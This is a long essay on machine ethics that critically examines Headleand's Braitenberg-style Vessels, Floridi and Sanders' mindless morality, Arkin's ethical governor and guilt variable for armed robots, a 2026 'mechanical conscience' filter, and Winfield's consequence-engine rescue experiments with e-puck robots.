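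The altruists' results are also hard to interpret. Headleand says they did so much worse than the utilitarians simply because they ignored their own welfare. But they also ignored contented neighbours, whose blue light would have slowed them down and given them more time to charge. He would have needed to test a Vessel with only one of these changes to find out which mattered more.

Headleand grants that survival is not an ideal criterion for ethical behaviour. An altruist that dies so that another can charge has arguably done what altruism requires. Still, about two thirds of the Vessels died when there was only one lamp. Every Vessel in these runs was an altruist, so those that died were also neighbours that the others were supposed to help.

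### Which way the welfare score should run

The thesis gives this formula for the welfare score, *V*:

*V* = 0.5 × (*d* − *r*)/(*R* − *r*) + (*p* − 0.5) − *b*

Here *d* is the Vessel's distance from the lamp, *R* is the greatest distance at which it can charge, and *r* is the distance within which coming closer brings no further benefit. The battery's charge, *p*, runs from 0 to 1, and *b* is 0.5 if another Vessel has hit this one and 0 otherwise.

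The first term increases as the Vessel moves away from the lamp, but Headleand says in the text that pleasure increases as the Vessel gets closer. Replacing *d* − *r* with *R* − *d* would make the formula agree with the text. The table compares the two versions for a lamp with *r* = 1 and *R* = 5.

| Situation | As printed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the lamp (*d* = 1), full battery | 0.5 | 1.0 |
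| Halfway out (*d* = 3), full battery | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At the edge (*d* = 5), full battery | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Beside the lamp, battery at 20% | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| At the edge, battery at 20% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| At the edge, battery at 20%, just hit | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The simulation probably used the reversed version of the formula, which would mean the thesis contains a misprint. Headleand reports that the hedonists packed around a lamp had a full welfare of 1, but the printed formula gives a Vessel beside the lamp at most 0.5. He also says that the score always lies between −1 and +1, but within charging range this is true of both versions.

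Even if the program had used the printed version, the egoists and hedonists would have moved in the same way, because the score only sets the colour of the light on top and these types have no sensor for that colour. The hedonist responds to lamps and bumps, not to its pleasure score.

The error would have affected how the utilitarians behaved. A Vessel at the edge with a nearly empty battery would have glowed slightly blue, so its neighbours would have been more likely to stay where they were. But no part of a Vessel checks whether the colour matches its condition, so the wiring would have worked equally well with either formula.

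The printed formula is a mistake because Headleand meant the light to show how well a Vessel was doing, and he counted closeness to a lamp as doing well. This is a functional norm set by the designer. If another programmer wanted to simulate creatures that dislike bright light, the same formula could be correct.

The Vessels' survival could provide a standard that doesn't depend on Headleand's intentions if someone built new generations by copying the Vessels that survived. The colour signal might then acquire the function of getting neighbours to move, because it had helped earlier Vessels to survive. Headleand suggests a similar process, called "pragmatic ethics", in which people would vary the wiring at random and copy whatever produced desirable behaviour. But people would still decide what was desirable. In the simulations he ran, he designed every type himself, and dying more often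 did not make the altruists any less correct.

### What the intentional stance can predict

The intentional stance is one of Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics, so to predict a Vessel's behavior she would calculate the currents in its circuits. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, so she only needs to know that red light speeds up the Vessel's motors. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

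The intentional stance is most useful when the other two are impractical. People playing against a chess program cannot trace its calculations, but they can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett thought that if treating a system as a believer predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really is a believer, and no further fact about its inner workings could show otherwise.

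The stance works up to a point with the altruist Vessel. Anyone who assumes that it wants its neighbours to charge will correctly predict that it leaves the lamp when a Vessel with a low battery arrives. But suppose two altruists with low batteries meet far from any lamp. Each detects the other's red light and speeds up, which helps neither of them. A reader could predict this from the wiring diagram, but not by assuming that the Vessels want to help. The altruist also doesn't keep enough energy to go on helping, as a person who wanted to help others would.

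The intentional stance adds little here, because the design stance is easy to apply and gives better predictions. Dennett could accept this, since he thought that belief comes in degrees and that simple devices have very little of what makes attributing beliefs worthwhile. Even if a Vessel passed the test, that would show only that it had beliefs and desires, and someone can want others to do well without judging that it is right to help them.

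An experimenter can change an agent's mechanism as well as observe its behavior. Sanyal did this with a simulated agent that holds one item of food and can eat it or pass it to a hungry partner. Unlike a Vessel, this agent plans by predicting its own internal state after each possible action and picking the action with the best score. In one condition, it had access to the partner's energy level, but this didn't affect its own state, and it ate the food. In another, the partner's distress increased its own. When this effect was strong enough, the agent passed the food on and ended with an energy level of 0.54 instead of 0.79.

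Sanyal then disabled parts of the mechanism. The agent stopped helping when the coupling was switched off and when it received an incorrect signal about its partner's energy. The second result shows that helping depended on accurate information about the partner, not merely on an extra input. The same test would suit the altruist Vessel. If it left the lamp just as often when its colour sensor received random colours, there would be little reason to say it was responding to need.

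Such a test can show what information a behaviour depends on, but not that the agent cares. Sanyal says that the experiment is not evidence of empathy or altruism. The partner's condition could affect the agent's choice only through the coupling, so it is not surprising that removing the coupling ended the helping.

### Mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They define a moral agent as something that can perform actions for good or evil, and argue that this does not require free will or mental states. They call this "mind-less morality". Under this view, animals and organisations can also be moral agents.

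Their method depends on a *level of abstraction*, the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing a system. At a given level, something is an agent if it changes state in response to stimuli (interactivity), can also change state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

A Vessel is interactive, because light changes the speed of its motors. It arguably meets the condition of autonomy too, since its battery runs down by itself. But anyone who can see its fixed wiring would say that it is not adaptable. Headleand later built a Vessel that acts as an egoist when its own welfare is low and as an altruist otherwise. Someone who saw only its movements might say that it had changed its rules, while someone who could see the circuit would say that it had followed a single rule that included a switch.

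Floridi and Sanders treat an agent's morality as a threshold on the observed features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They think this is especially informative for software, where the features are numbers.

Suppose that Vessels do qualify as agents, and that the threshold forbids any Vessel to stay beside a lamp for more than ten time steps while a neighbour's battery is below 20%. An egoist that parked there and blocked a needy neighbour would be evil. An altruist that always left in time would be good, and a utilitarian that waited for a third needy neighbour could be evil. If the threshold instead forbade any Vessel to leave a lamp with its own battery below 20%, the altruist could be evil and the egoist good, although neither had changed.

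Critics have objected to both the levels and the thresholds. The chapter *levels of abstraction and morality* argues that Floridi and Sanders essentially count systems as moral agents because of the level at which they view them, and criticises their three conditions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between human moral agents and computers. It also considers whether a machine that changed its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. That question doesn't arise for an ordinary Vessel, which cannot change its wiring.

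The objection that ethics then depends on whoever describes the machine also applies to Dennett, but less strongly, because an observer who takes the intentional stance can be wrong. Her predictions can fail, as they do when two altruists meet in the dark. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, and that they require people to state which level they are using. This makes disagreements easier to locate, but it does not explain why one threshold is the *moral* one. To explain that, people would need reasons beyond the Vessel's observable features.

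### Designed to look altruistic

Headleand says that the Vessels' behaviour could be described as ethical from an observer's perspective, but he does not argue that they are ethical in the way a living creature may be. He uses the term "ethic-like" for an action that appears ethical without necessarily being driven by genuine ethical concerns. *Towards ethical robots* (2016), a conference paper he wrote with his supervisors, makes a stronger claim. Its abstract begins with machines "capable of making ethical judgements" and presents the Vessels as one possible solution.

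At the end of the thesis, Headleand distinguishes ethical agents from moral agents. He defines an artificial ethical agent as one that can act according to a set of morally defined considerations, which may come from its designer. An artificial moral agent must use an understanding of right and wrong to make decisions, and people must be able to hold it accountable for them. He concludes that his agents, including the Vessels, are ethical agents by this definition. He does not claim they are moral agents, though he speculates that morality might one day emerge from simple reactions, as Brooks thought intelligence could.

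The first conclusion depends on what "according to" means. A Vessel's movements can conform to egoism or altruism, but neither theory is a rule that the Vessel follows. Headleand rejects Moor's category of implicit ethical agents because it could describe almost any agent. His own category has a similar problem, since it includes an egoist with the same wiring as a machine that Braitenberg designed with no ethical theory in mind. Headleand also mentions the mousetrap when he discusses objections to artificial moral agents. A mousetrap links a sensor to an action, but whoever set it is responsible for the result, and the same seems true of a Vessel.

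His other evidence comes from observers. He later simulated crowds of more human-like characters, with simulated emotions, and asked people to identify the ethical theory behind each crowd's behaviour. They did better than chance, but some refused to call the egoists' behaviour ethically motivated, even though he had given them a definition of egoism. In the same experiment, 39 of 78 participants ranked the egoists as the most believable characters, so people could find a behaviour convincing without agreeing that it was ethically motivated.

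Headleand wanted believability because he was designing characters for films and games. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the value a thing embodies depends partly on what its designer made it for. A stage dagger with a retractable blade resembles a weapon, but its makers designed it to entertain an audience safely. Similarly, Headleand designed the altruist Vessel to resemble altruism so that he could explore how simple machines could simulate ethical behaviour, so if it embodies a value, that value is most likely knowledge.

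Helping its neighbours was certainly part of what Headleand wanted the altruist to simulate, since he wired it to move away when they were low on power. But nobody in the simulation could benefit, because the neighbours' welfare was only a number that set the colour of a light.

The same wiring could embody a value in a different setting. Several hospital robots might carry patient monitors and share one charging point. An engineer could give them the utilitarian's circuit so that a robot with plenty of charge would make way for one whose monitor was about to shut down. If this kept the monitors running, the circuit would embody patient safety, even though the robots would understand nothing about patients.

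## A weapon that withholds fire: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a component for armed robots that checks each proposed attack against rules taken from the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. A Vessel has no such check, because its wiring turns light directly into movement. Communications of the ACM reported that Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, and that it was unclear whether the Department of Defense would ever use the system.

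Arkin called the component an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Like Watt's governor, it sits between the part that produces the action and the part that carries it out.

### From stimulus to permitted response

In Arkin's formal description, a behaviour maps each stimulus the robot senses to a response. A stimulus consists of a category, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the identification is. If the number is below a threshold that people chose before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better view.

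Let *P* be the set of all responses the robot could make, from turning left to releasing a bomb. Some of these are lethal, and only some of the lethal ones are ethical. By "ethical" Arkin means that they comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell a force when it may fire. The governor has to ensure that every response *ρ* the robot carries out satisfies

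*ρ* ∉ *P*<sub>l-unethical</sub>

where *P*<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of unethical lethal responses. If the controller proposes a response from that set, the governor replaces it with a permissible one or with the null response, which means not firing.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe how the governor decides whether to allow an attack. It first checks that the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. It then checks the prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any applies. If none does, it looks for an obligation in the rules of engagement, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, the robot holds fire. Otherwise, the governor compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others.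 If every combination would do too much harm, the robot holds fire.

The robot therefore attacks only when a rule requires it to. This is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack enemy combatants without a specific order. But it leaves no room for mercy. A soldier who finds an enemy bathing in a river may decide not to shoot, even though he lawfully could. If the rules required the robot to attack, it would fire unless an operator stopped it.

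### The cemetery and the taxi

Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation. An unmanned aircraft flew a fixed route with permission to attack enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks inside marked "kill zones". The expected targets were not very important, so the program allowed little harm to bystanders. The researchers set the ordinary controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

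In one test, loosely modelled on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a kill zone, and the controller issues a command to attack. Before the command reaches the weapons, an evidence module turns the sensor data and the mission map into logical statements, including that the target is in the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The governor retrieves the active constraints from memory. One of them forbids attacking a target that the sensors have identified if it is near a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the command. The aircraft resumes its patrol, and the system reports to the human commander which constraint prevented the attack.

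The constraint refers only to a place, although the result looks like respect for mourners. This prohibition would not have applied if the mourners had gathered in an open field. The governor would still have blocked the attack if the soldiers had been setting up a mortar among the graves, even though cultural property can lose its legal protection when an army uses it for fighting.

In another simulation, the aircraft finds a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. An obligation requires an attack, and no prohibition rules one out altogether. The program rejects every position from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. It treats the prohibitions as absolute but weighs other harm to civilians against the importance of the target. Arkin and his co-authors associate the prohibitions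 with rights and the weighing with utilitarianism.

The governor seems to be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it stores prohibitions and obligations as data and draws conclusions from them. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would classify it as implicit if someone could prove that it never permits a forbidden attack. Under either classification, it can infer that a target is near a cemetery but cannot infer why cemeteries should matter to anyone.

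### A variable called guilt

The governor acts before an attack. Arkin's group added an "ethical adaptor" to respond when an attack does more harm than expected. After each attack, the robot compares the harm it observes with the harm it predicted. If the difference exceeds a set margin, the adaptor increases a variable called guilt, which also increases when human operators criticize the robot.

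The variable cannot fall during a mission. Each class of weapon has a threshold, with the lowest thresholds for the most destructive weapons, and the robot can no longer use a class once the variable passes its threshold. When the variable reaches its maximum, the robot can use no weapons, though it can still do reconnaissance. Only an operator's override or a review after the mission can restore its use of weapons.

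Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* measures how bad the outcome was, *θ* is a guilt threshold for the particular robot, and *a* gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. In one simulation, a bomb unexpectedly killed two noncombatants and damaged a building. Each death counted 1, the excess over the permitted casualties counted 50, and the excess damage to buildings counted 25. The mission was of medium importance, so *a* was 0.75. The researchers left out *θ*, which gave

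0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum was 100, and 57.75 was enough to disable the bombs. The robot attacked its next target with missiles, killed more noncombatants and reached the maximum. The researchers describe the weights as arbitrary placeholders. Still, a single friendly casualty had infinite weight, a strange choice for a system meant to protect noncombatants.

They also state that the robot has no internal sense of guilt like a human's. If a programmer renamed the "guilt" variable "damage score", the robot would behave exactly as before, just as the factory arm would if its engineers renamed "person present". The name "guilt" does show where the formula came from, and there is a real similarity, since guilt often makes people hold back from repeating what they did. But the variable is more like penalty points on a driving licence, which build up with each offence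 until the driver loses her licence, whether or not she is sorry.

People can also feel guilty about harm they foresaw. Unless an operator criticises the robot, the adaptor increases its variable only when the harm exceeds the prediction. If the program had predicted the deaths of the people in the taxi and no operator had objected, the variable would have stayed the same, whereas a human pilot might think about those deaths for years. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will need to interpret and respond to human blame, because they will sometimes make mistakes. The adaptor does this only crudely, because it adds an operator's criticism to a total from which the robot cannot identify the wrong act.

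Arkin and his co-authors admit that they have no model of compassion, but argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion", because the laws already contain it. They confuse a value that people built into the rules with a value that the robot has. A prison guard who feeds the inmates only because a humane regulation requires it may not be humane himself.

### The comparison with soldiers

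The hypothesis behind the project, which Arkin defended in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, is that intelligent robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers currently do. Robots do not get angry or frightened, and they could use more sensors than a soldier and process the information faster.

According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin's assessment of soldiers relies mainly on a 2006 study of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Troops admitted to committing war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. These findings show that soldiers' conduct could improve a lot, but they are not evidence of whether a robot would do better.

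The evidence about robots comes from simulations like the ones above, in which the program blocked attacks that its constraints forbade, as designed. The simulations included no comparison with soldiers in the same situations. Arkin and his co-authors also assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which they acknowledged was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

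*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws a more cautious conclusion than Arkin does. It argues that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing such weapons and that states should not ban them now, but it does not claim that using them would be right overall. Its position requires only a reasonable chance that the hypothesis will prove true.

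### If the sensors cannot tell who is a civilian

How well the governor's rules protect civilians depends on the accuracy of the classifications it receives. Imagine a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants, and a sensor that classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It would correctly label 95 combatants, but would also label 495 civilians as combatants. A governor that never allowed an attack on anyone labelled a civilian would be working perfectly, yet about five out of six people it allowed the robot to attack would be civilians.

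Telling combatants from civilians often takes more than a clear image. The Future of Life Institute, which argues that autonomous weapons could not reliably comply with the law, gives the example of a soldier who sees a well-maintained children's bicycle and infers who is nearby. Engineers could add a rule about bicycles, but they would have to think of it in advance.

Under van de Poel and Kroes's definition, a robot with that sensor, like the badly designed pacemaker, would not embody the value its designers intended, because using it would not protect civilians. The governor itself is harder to classify, because even with a poor sensor it would make an armed robot less dangerous than the same robot without one, as a safety catch does for a rifle. The governor could therefore embody the protection of civilians as a component, even though the weapon as a whole would not.

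The answer also depends on where people use the weapon. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) argues that in certain restricted settings the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics admit, but that ethical use in cities is unlikely for the foreseeable future. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes a similar proposal by the philosopher Burri, who thinks the robots need not be sophisticated moral deliberators, because a conscientious commander could deploy them only where they can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. If the manual restricted the robot to such places, the restriction would be part of its use plan, and the robot might embody the protection of civilians there. As with the manual that orders everyone out of the room, this works only if the restriction is realistic and armies can be expected to obey it.

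### Whether morality can be written down

Better sensors would not satisfy Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), who in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* looked for objections to autonomous weapons that would hold however good the technology became. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument about codifying morality as follows:

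1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

To support the second premise, they cite philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however carefully it was drawn up, would seem wrong in some cases. They also point out that even philosophers who believe in general principles usually think people need judgment to apply them. Someone who accepts the rule "keep your promises", for example, still has to recognise when an emergency excuses breaking one.

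The laws of war use words that call for judgment, so Arkin could not avoid the problem by replying that his governor needs only those laws, which lawyers have already written down, and not the whole of morality. The laws forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The prototype replaces "excessive" with a table that sets how much harm to bystanders is permitted for targets of importance 1 to 5: none for 1, low for 2, medium for 3 and 4, and high for 5. The researchers call these values purely hypothetical. Better values would not remove the problem, because someone would still have to judge how important a bridge is and how much harm is "medium".

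The first premise is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine could learn from a large set of examples, without anyone having to write the principles down. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because developers now train most advanced AI systems on examples. Purves and his co-authors cite Jonathan Dancy in support of the second premise, but he rejected the first, suggesting that a machine could pick out the appropriate act without any principles.

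Purves and colleagues think moral judgment may require consciousness or practical wisdom, which on their view no program could have. If so, a machine that had learned to give the right answers would still not be judging. This objection depends on what a machine must have, besides the right answers, to count as judging, rather than on whether anyone can codify morality.

### Acting for the right reasons

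The argument about codifying morality also leaves open whether a robot without moral judgment could be preferable in practice to a soldier who has it. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation. A robot without moral judgment does so only 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to justify the soldier's additional victims on the grounds that he could make moral judgments.

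Purves and his co-authors therefore add an argument that applies even to a machine that always does the right thing. It resembles Immanuel Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty, since he does what duty requires, but he would be acting from duty only if he charged the fair price because it was right.

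This adds to the earlier distinction between conforming to a rule and following it, because the shopkeeper does follow a rule. The governor is closer to following one than a lorry with a speed limiter is, since a stored prohibition causes it to block the attack. But it has no motive, such as profit or duty, for accepting the prohibition. Moor wrote that explicit ethical agents act from ethics, but the governor does not act from ethics in Kant's sense.

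Purves and colleagues support their argument with two cases about human soldiers. In one, a racist soldier longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group, and a just war lets him do so lawfully. In the other, a sociopathic soldier obeys all the rules but cannot be moved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either soldier to fight, even if he never broke a rule. Just war theory also requires a right intention for going to war, and Purves and colleagues think a similar requirement applies to the fighting itself.

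They then argue that a machine resembles the sociopath. On one common theory, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, while another requires taking some fact to count in favour of the action. They think a machine can meet neither requirement, so it cannot act for the right reasons when it decides whom to kill. In their view, this always counts against using such weapons, but it could be outweighed if the machine made far fewer mistakes, so using them is not always wrong.

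### What the people in its sights are owed

A natural reply is that people on a battlefield are owed correct treatment, not good motives. A civilian has a right not to be attacked. If the governor blocks an attack on her, it respects that right as fully as a compassionate soldier would, and it is hard to see what else she could demand. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made a related point: a pilot deciding whether he may bomb a target should consider what the bombs would hit and what the attack would achieve, and it would be odd for him to examine his own motives. Motives may still matter when we assess the pilot's character, but this doesn't apply to a governor, which has no character.

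The sociopath's case is also weaker support than it seems. People may be uneasy about him because they expect him to break the rules once nobody is watching. Much of that unease may disappear if we assume he never will. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers do not reliably act for the right reasons. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will only probably act for a right one.

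The reply is less convincing for the enemy soldiers whom the robot does attack. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by other human beings, but keep that right against machines because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also start from just war theory but defend such weapons. They mainly ask whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, which a weapon can do without understanding anything.

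Another reply is that the designers' reasons may be enough. The officer who launches a guided missile has reasons for doing so, though the missile has none. Engineers may have written the governor's prohibitions out of concern for civilians, and Burri's conscientious commander decides where the robot may operate. Purves and his co-authors would answer that the officer chooses the missile's target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own.

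They accept this answer's awkward result for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A mine with a sensor that kept it from exploding under civilians would be choosing whom to kill, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine. They add that sparing civilians might outweigh the objection. But the sensor only prevents explosions. A soldier killed by the improved mine would have been killed by the ordinary one too, so it is unclear what new complaint he would have. The same is true of the governor when it only blocks attacks that the robot would otherwise have made.

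If the designers' reasons are enough, they support only the claim that people built a value into the weapon, not that the weapon is able to judge anything. The commander would still be answerable for choosing to use it, and could not rely on the machine to have the right reasons.

### Mechanical conscience

Engineers have since extended the governor to other kinds of robots. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) trace a line of work from Arkin to Alan Winfield's "consequence engine", which simulates the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one. They also describe two systems from 2026, a governor for robotic manipulation and a design called GRACE, that combine learned risk estimates with explicit rules about obligations. Both keep reasoning about norms separate from pursuing the task so that people can inspect and challenge that reasoning.

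Their own proposal, published in May 2026, is a filter between a robot's controller and its motors. Arkin's governor either allows an attack or blocks it, although it can also look for an alternative. The mechanical conscience adjusts actions by degrees. Engineers write a function for each norm that is negative when an action violates it, and the size of the number shows how serious the violation is. If the controller proposes an action *u*<sub>0</sub>, the filter chooses the action *u* that minimises

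(*u* − *u*<sub>0</sub>)² + *η* × *Ψ*(*u*)

where *Ψ* is the weighted sum of the violations and *η* sets the strength of the correction. The first part keeps the action close to the original proposal, and the second penalises violations.

For example, a delivery robot's controller might propose a speed of 3 metres per second where the norm allows 2. Here *Ψ* is the amount by which the speed exceeds 2. If *η* is 2, the filter lowers the speed to 2, but if *η* is 1, it lowers it only to 2.5, which still breaks the limit. A weak correction therefore changes an action less than is necessary to make it acceptable, although Batzorig and colleagues say the filter changes it only as much as is necessary. This might be tolerable for a delivery robot, but in Arkin's hospital example it could reduce the bombing slightly without preventing it.

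The proposal also includes "mechanical guilt", a running total of violations that human overseers can monitor. Later violations may count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation at step 50 counts only about half a per cent as much as the same violation at the start, although guilt does not normally shrink just because a wrong was committed later. The researchers also define "resonant dependability", a kind of lasting trust between people and machines, as expected guilt approaching zero over time. But a total of violations can never go down, so it can approach zero only if the machine never commits any.

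The main test used four simulated agents crossing a shared space. Without a filter, agents came too close to each other in 18.7 per cent of time steps. A filter that considered each agent separately reduced the figure only to 17.9 per cent, because none of its norms concerned the distance between agents. Adding such norms reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and adding a norm against deadlock reduced it to 2.4 per cent. Meanwhile, the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent. The researchers have yet to test the filter on physical robots or compare it directly with an ethical governor.

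They also assume that engineers can specify the norms in advance, though they acknowledge that norms may be unstated or disputed. A required distance between agents is easy to express as a number, but an engineer who wanted a function for "excessive" harm to civilians would face the same difficulty Arkin's group had with its table.

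## A robot that blocks a fall: Winfield's rescue experiments

Arkin's governor can stop a robot from harming people, but it never sends the robot to help someone who is in danger from another cause. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to build a robot that would. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) gives the example of a person who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement because he isn't looking where he is going. Most bystanders would step in, and they can do so only because they can predict what will happen to him. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small robot a mechanical version of this ability.

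### The consequence engine

Before the robot acts, a program called the consequence engine tests each possible next action in the robot's simulation of itself and its surroundings. The engine predicts what each action would do to the robot and to anyone nearby. An evaluator gives each outcome a danger score, and a layer of "safety/ethical logic" compares the scores. The result changes which action the robot's ordinary controller selects. Without the engine, the robot could still drive around, but it would not predict the results of its actions.

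The engine restarted every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement. The researchers wanted it to look 10 seconds ahead for each action, which left time to simulate about 30 actions.

Winfield first described the design as a way to keep a robot safe. The engine would rule out dangerous actions, and the controller would choose among the rest. In Robohub's *Ethical robots*, he argued that extending this to ethical behaviour was surprisingly easy. The engine can predict what will happen to other moving things as well as to the robot, so engineers only have to score those outcomes too and add a rule about whose score comes first.

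### A collision as the least harmful choice

Winfield and his co-authors explain the rule with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
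| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the lowest score for the human. Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still, and she would fall.

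Winfield and colleagues point out that this closely matches Asimov's first law, including its ban on letting a human come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that the match makes the robot ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

In his 2025 talk, Winfield described the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score for robot and human. The totals in the example are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so this rule also selects the collision. But the two rules set different priorities, and they would select different actions if the collision damaged the robot badly enough to raise its own score from 4 to 7. The collision's total would then be 11, so the robot would let the human fall under the combined rule but still block her under the original one. Under the original rule, the robot's score doesn't count whenever the human's scores differ at all, so the robot would go into the hole to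 spare someone an injury as minor as a stubbed toe.

### One proxy human, then two

The researchers tested the engine with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. One e-puck, the rescuer, had the consequence engine. Another, the proxy, stood in for the human. The proxy could not detect the hole, but it had infrared sensors and a Braitenberg-style reflex that turned it away from obstacles. The rescuer could therefore divert the proxy without hitting it, by moving into its path.

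In the first set of trials, the rescuer was alone. The hole lay on the straight path to its goal, and the rescuer went around it in every run. In the second set, the proxy drove straight at the hole. In every run, the rescuer left its route once the simulation predicted a fall, intercepted the proxy before it fell, and then continued to its goal.

The third set had two proxies, both heading for the hole from the same distance. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs, the rescuer saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

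The perfect score with one proxy shows that the mechanism works, but the conditions were very favourable. A motion-tracking system gave the rescuer the position of everything, and the simulation ran on a laptop connected to the robot over wifi. The researchers had programmed the layout of the arena into the simulator, so the robot could not have responded to a change in it. The simulator also projected the proxy's path as a straight line at constant speed. The proxy nearly moved that way, and the half-second updates corrected small errors, but a startled person might step around the robot and fall in anyway.

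In the trials, the engine rated 30 points the robot could move to by adding up "potential functions" instead of using the scores from 0 to 10. These functions work like slopes that draw the robot towards some places. One drew the rescuer towards its goal. A stronger one drew the rescuer towards a proxy, but only when the simulation predicted danger to that proxy.

### Why the rescuer switched

According to Robohub, the rescuer often had time to save one proxy but wasted that time on what Winfield called "dithering". It set off towards one proxy, turned towards the other and reached neither in time.

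The engine kept no record of its previous choice, so it did not favor a rescue already begun. Every half second, it rated all the options again from the robots' current positions. Since the two proxies were in almost equal danger, a small change could switch its choice from one to the other. In one run, the rescuer had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds, about ten rounds of rating later, it had missed its chance to save either proxy.

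When the rescuer did save a proxy, it was partly by luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the simulation predicted danger to one proxy slightly earlier, so the rescuer dealt with that one first. In three runs, it did so quickly enough to reach the second as well.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, blamed the robot's lack of memory, but thought making it stick to its first decision would be just as bad. Such a robot might keep chasing a proxy it could no longer reach. In these trials, though, it would probably have done better than a robot that lost both proxies in 14 runs. Engineers could also add a small bonus for continuing the current action, so that the robot would switch only when the other proxy was clearly in more danger. Thermostats use a similar margin to avoid turning a boiler on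 and off every few seconds.

The researchers deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the proxies because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is a good reason to leave out a rule such as "save the child first". But a rule against constantly switching between the proxies favours neither of them, so engineers could add it without settling any ethical question.

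### Whether the rescuer faced a dilemma

Winfield called the third set of trials a "balanced" ethical dilemma. Philosophers usually define a moral dilemma as a situation in which someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. The trials fit this definition only loosely, since the rescuer saved both proxies three times. Even when it could not save both, most people would think it should save one of them, no matter which.

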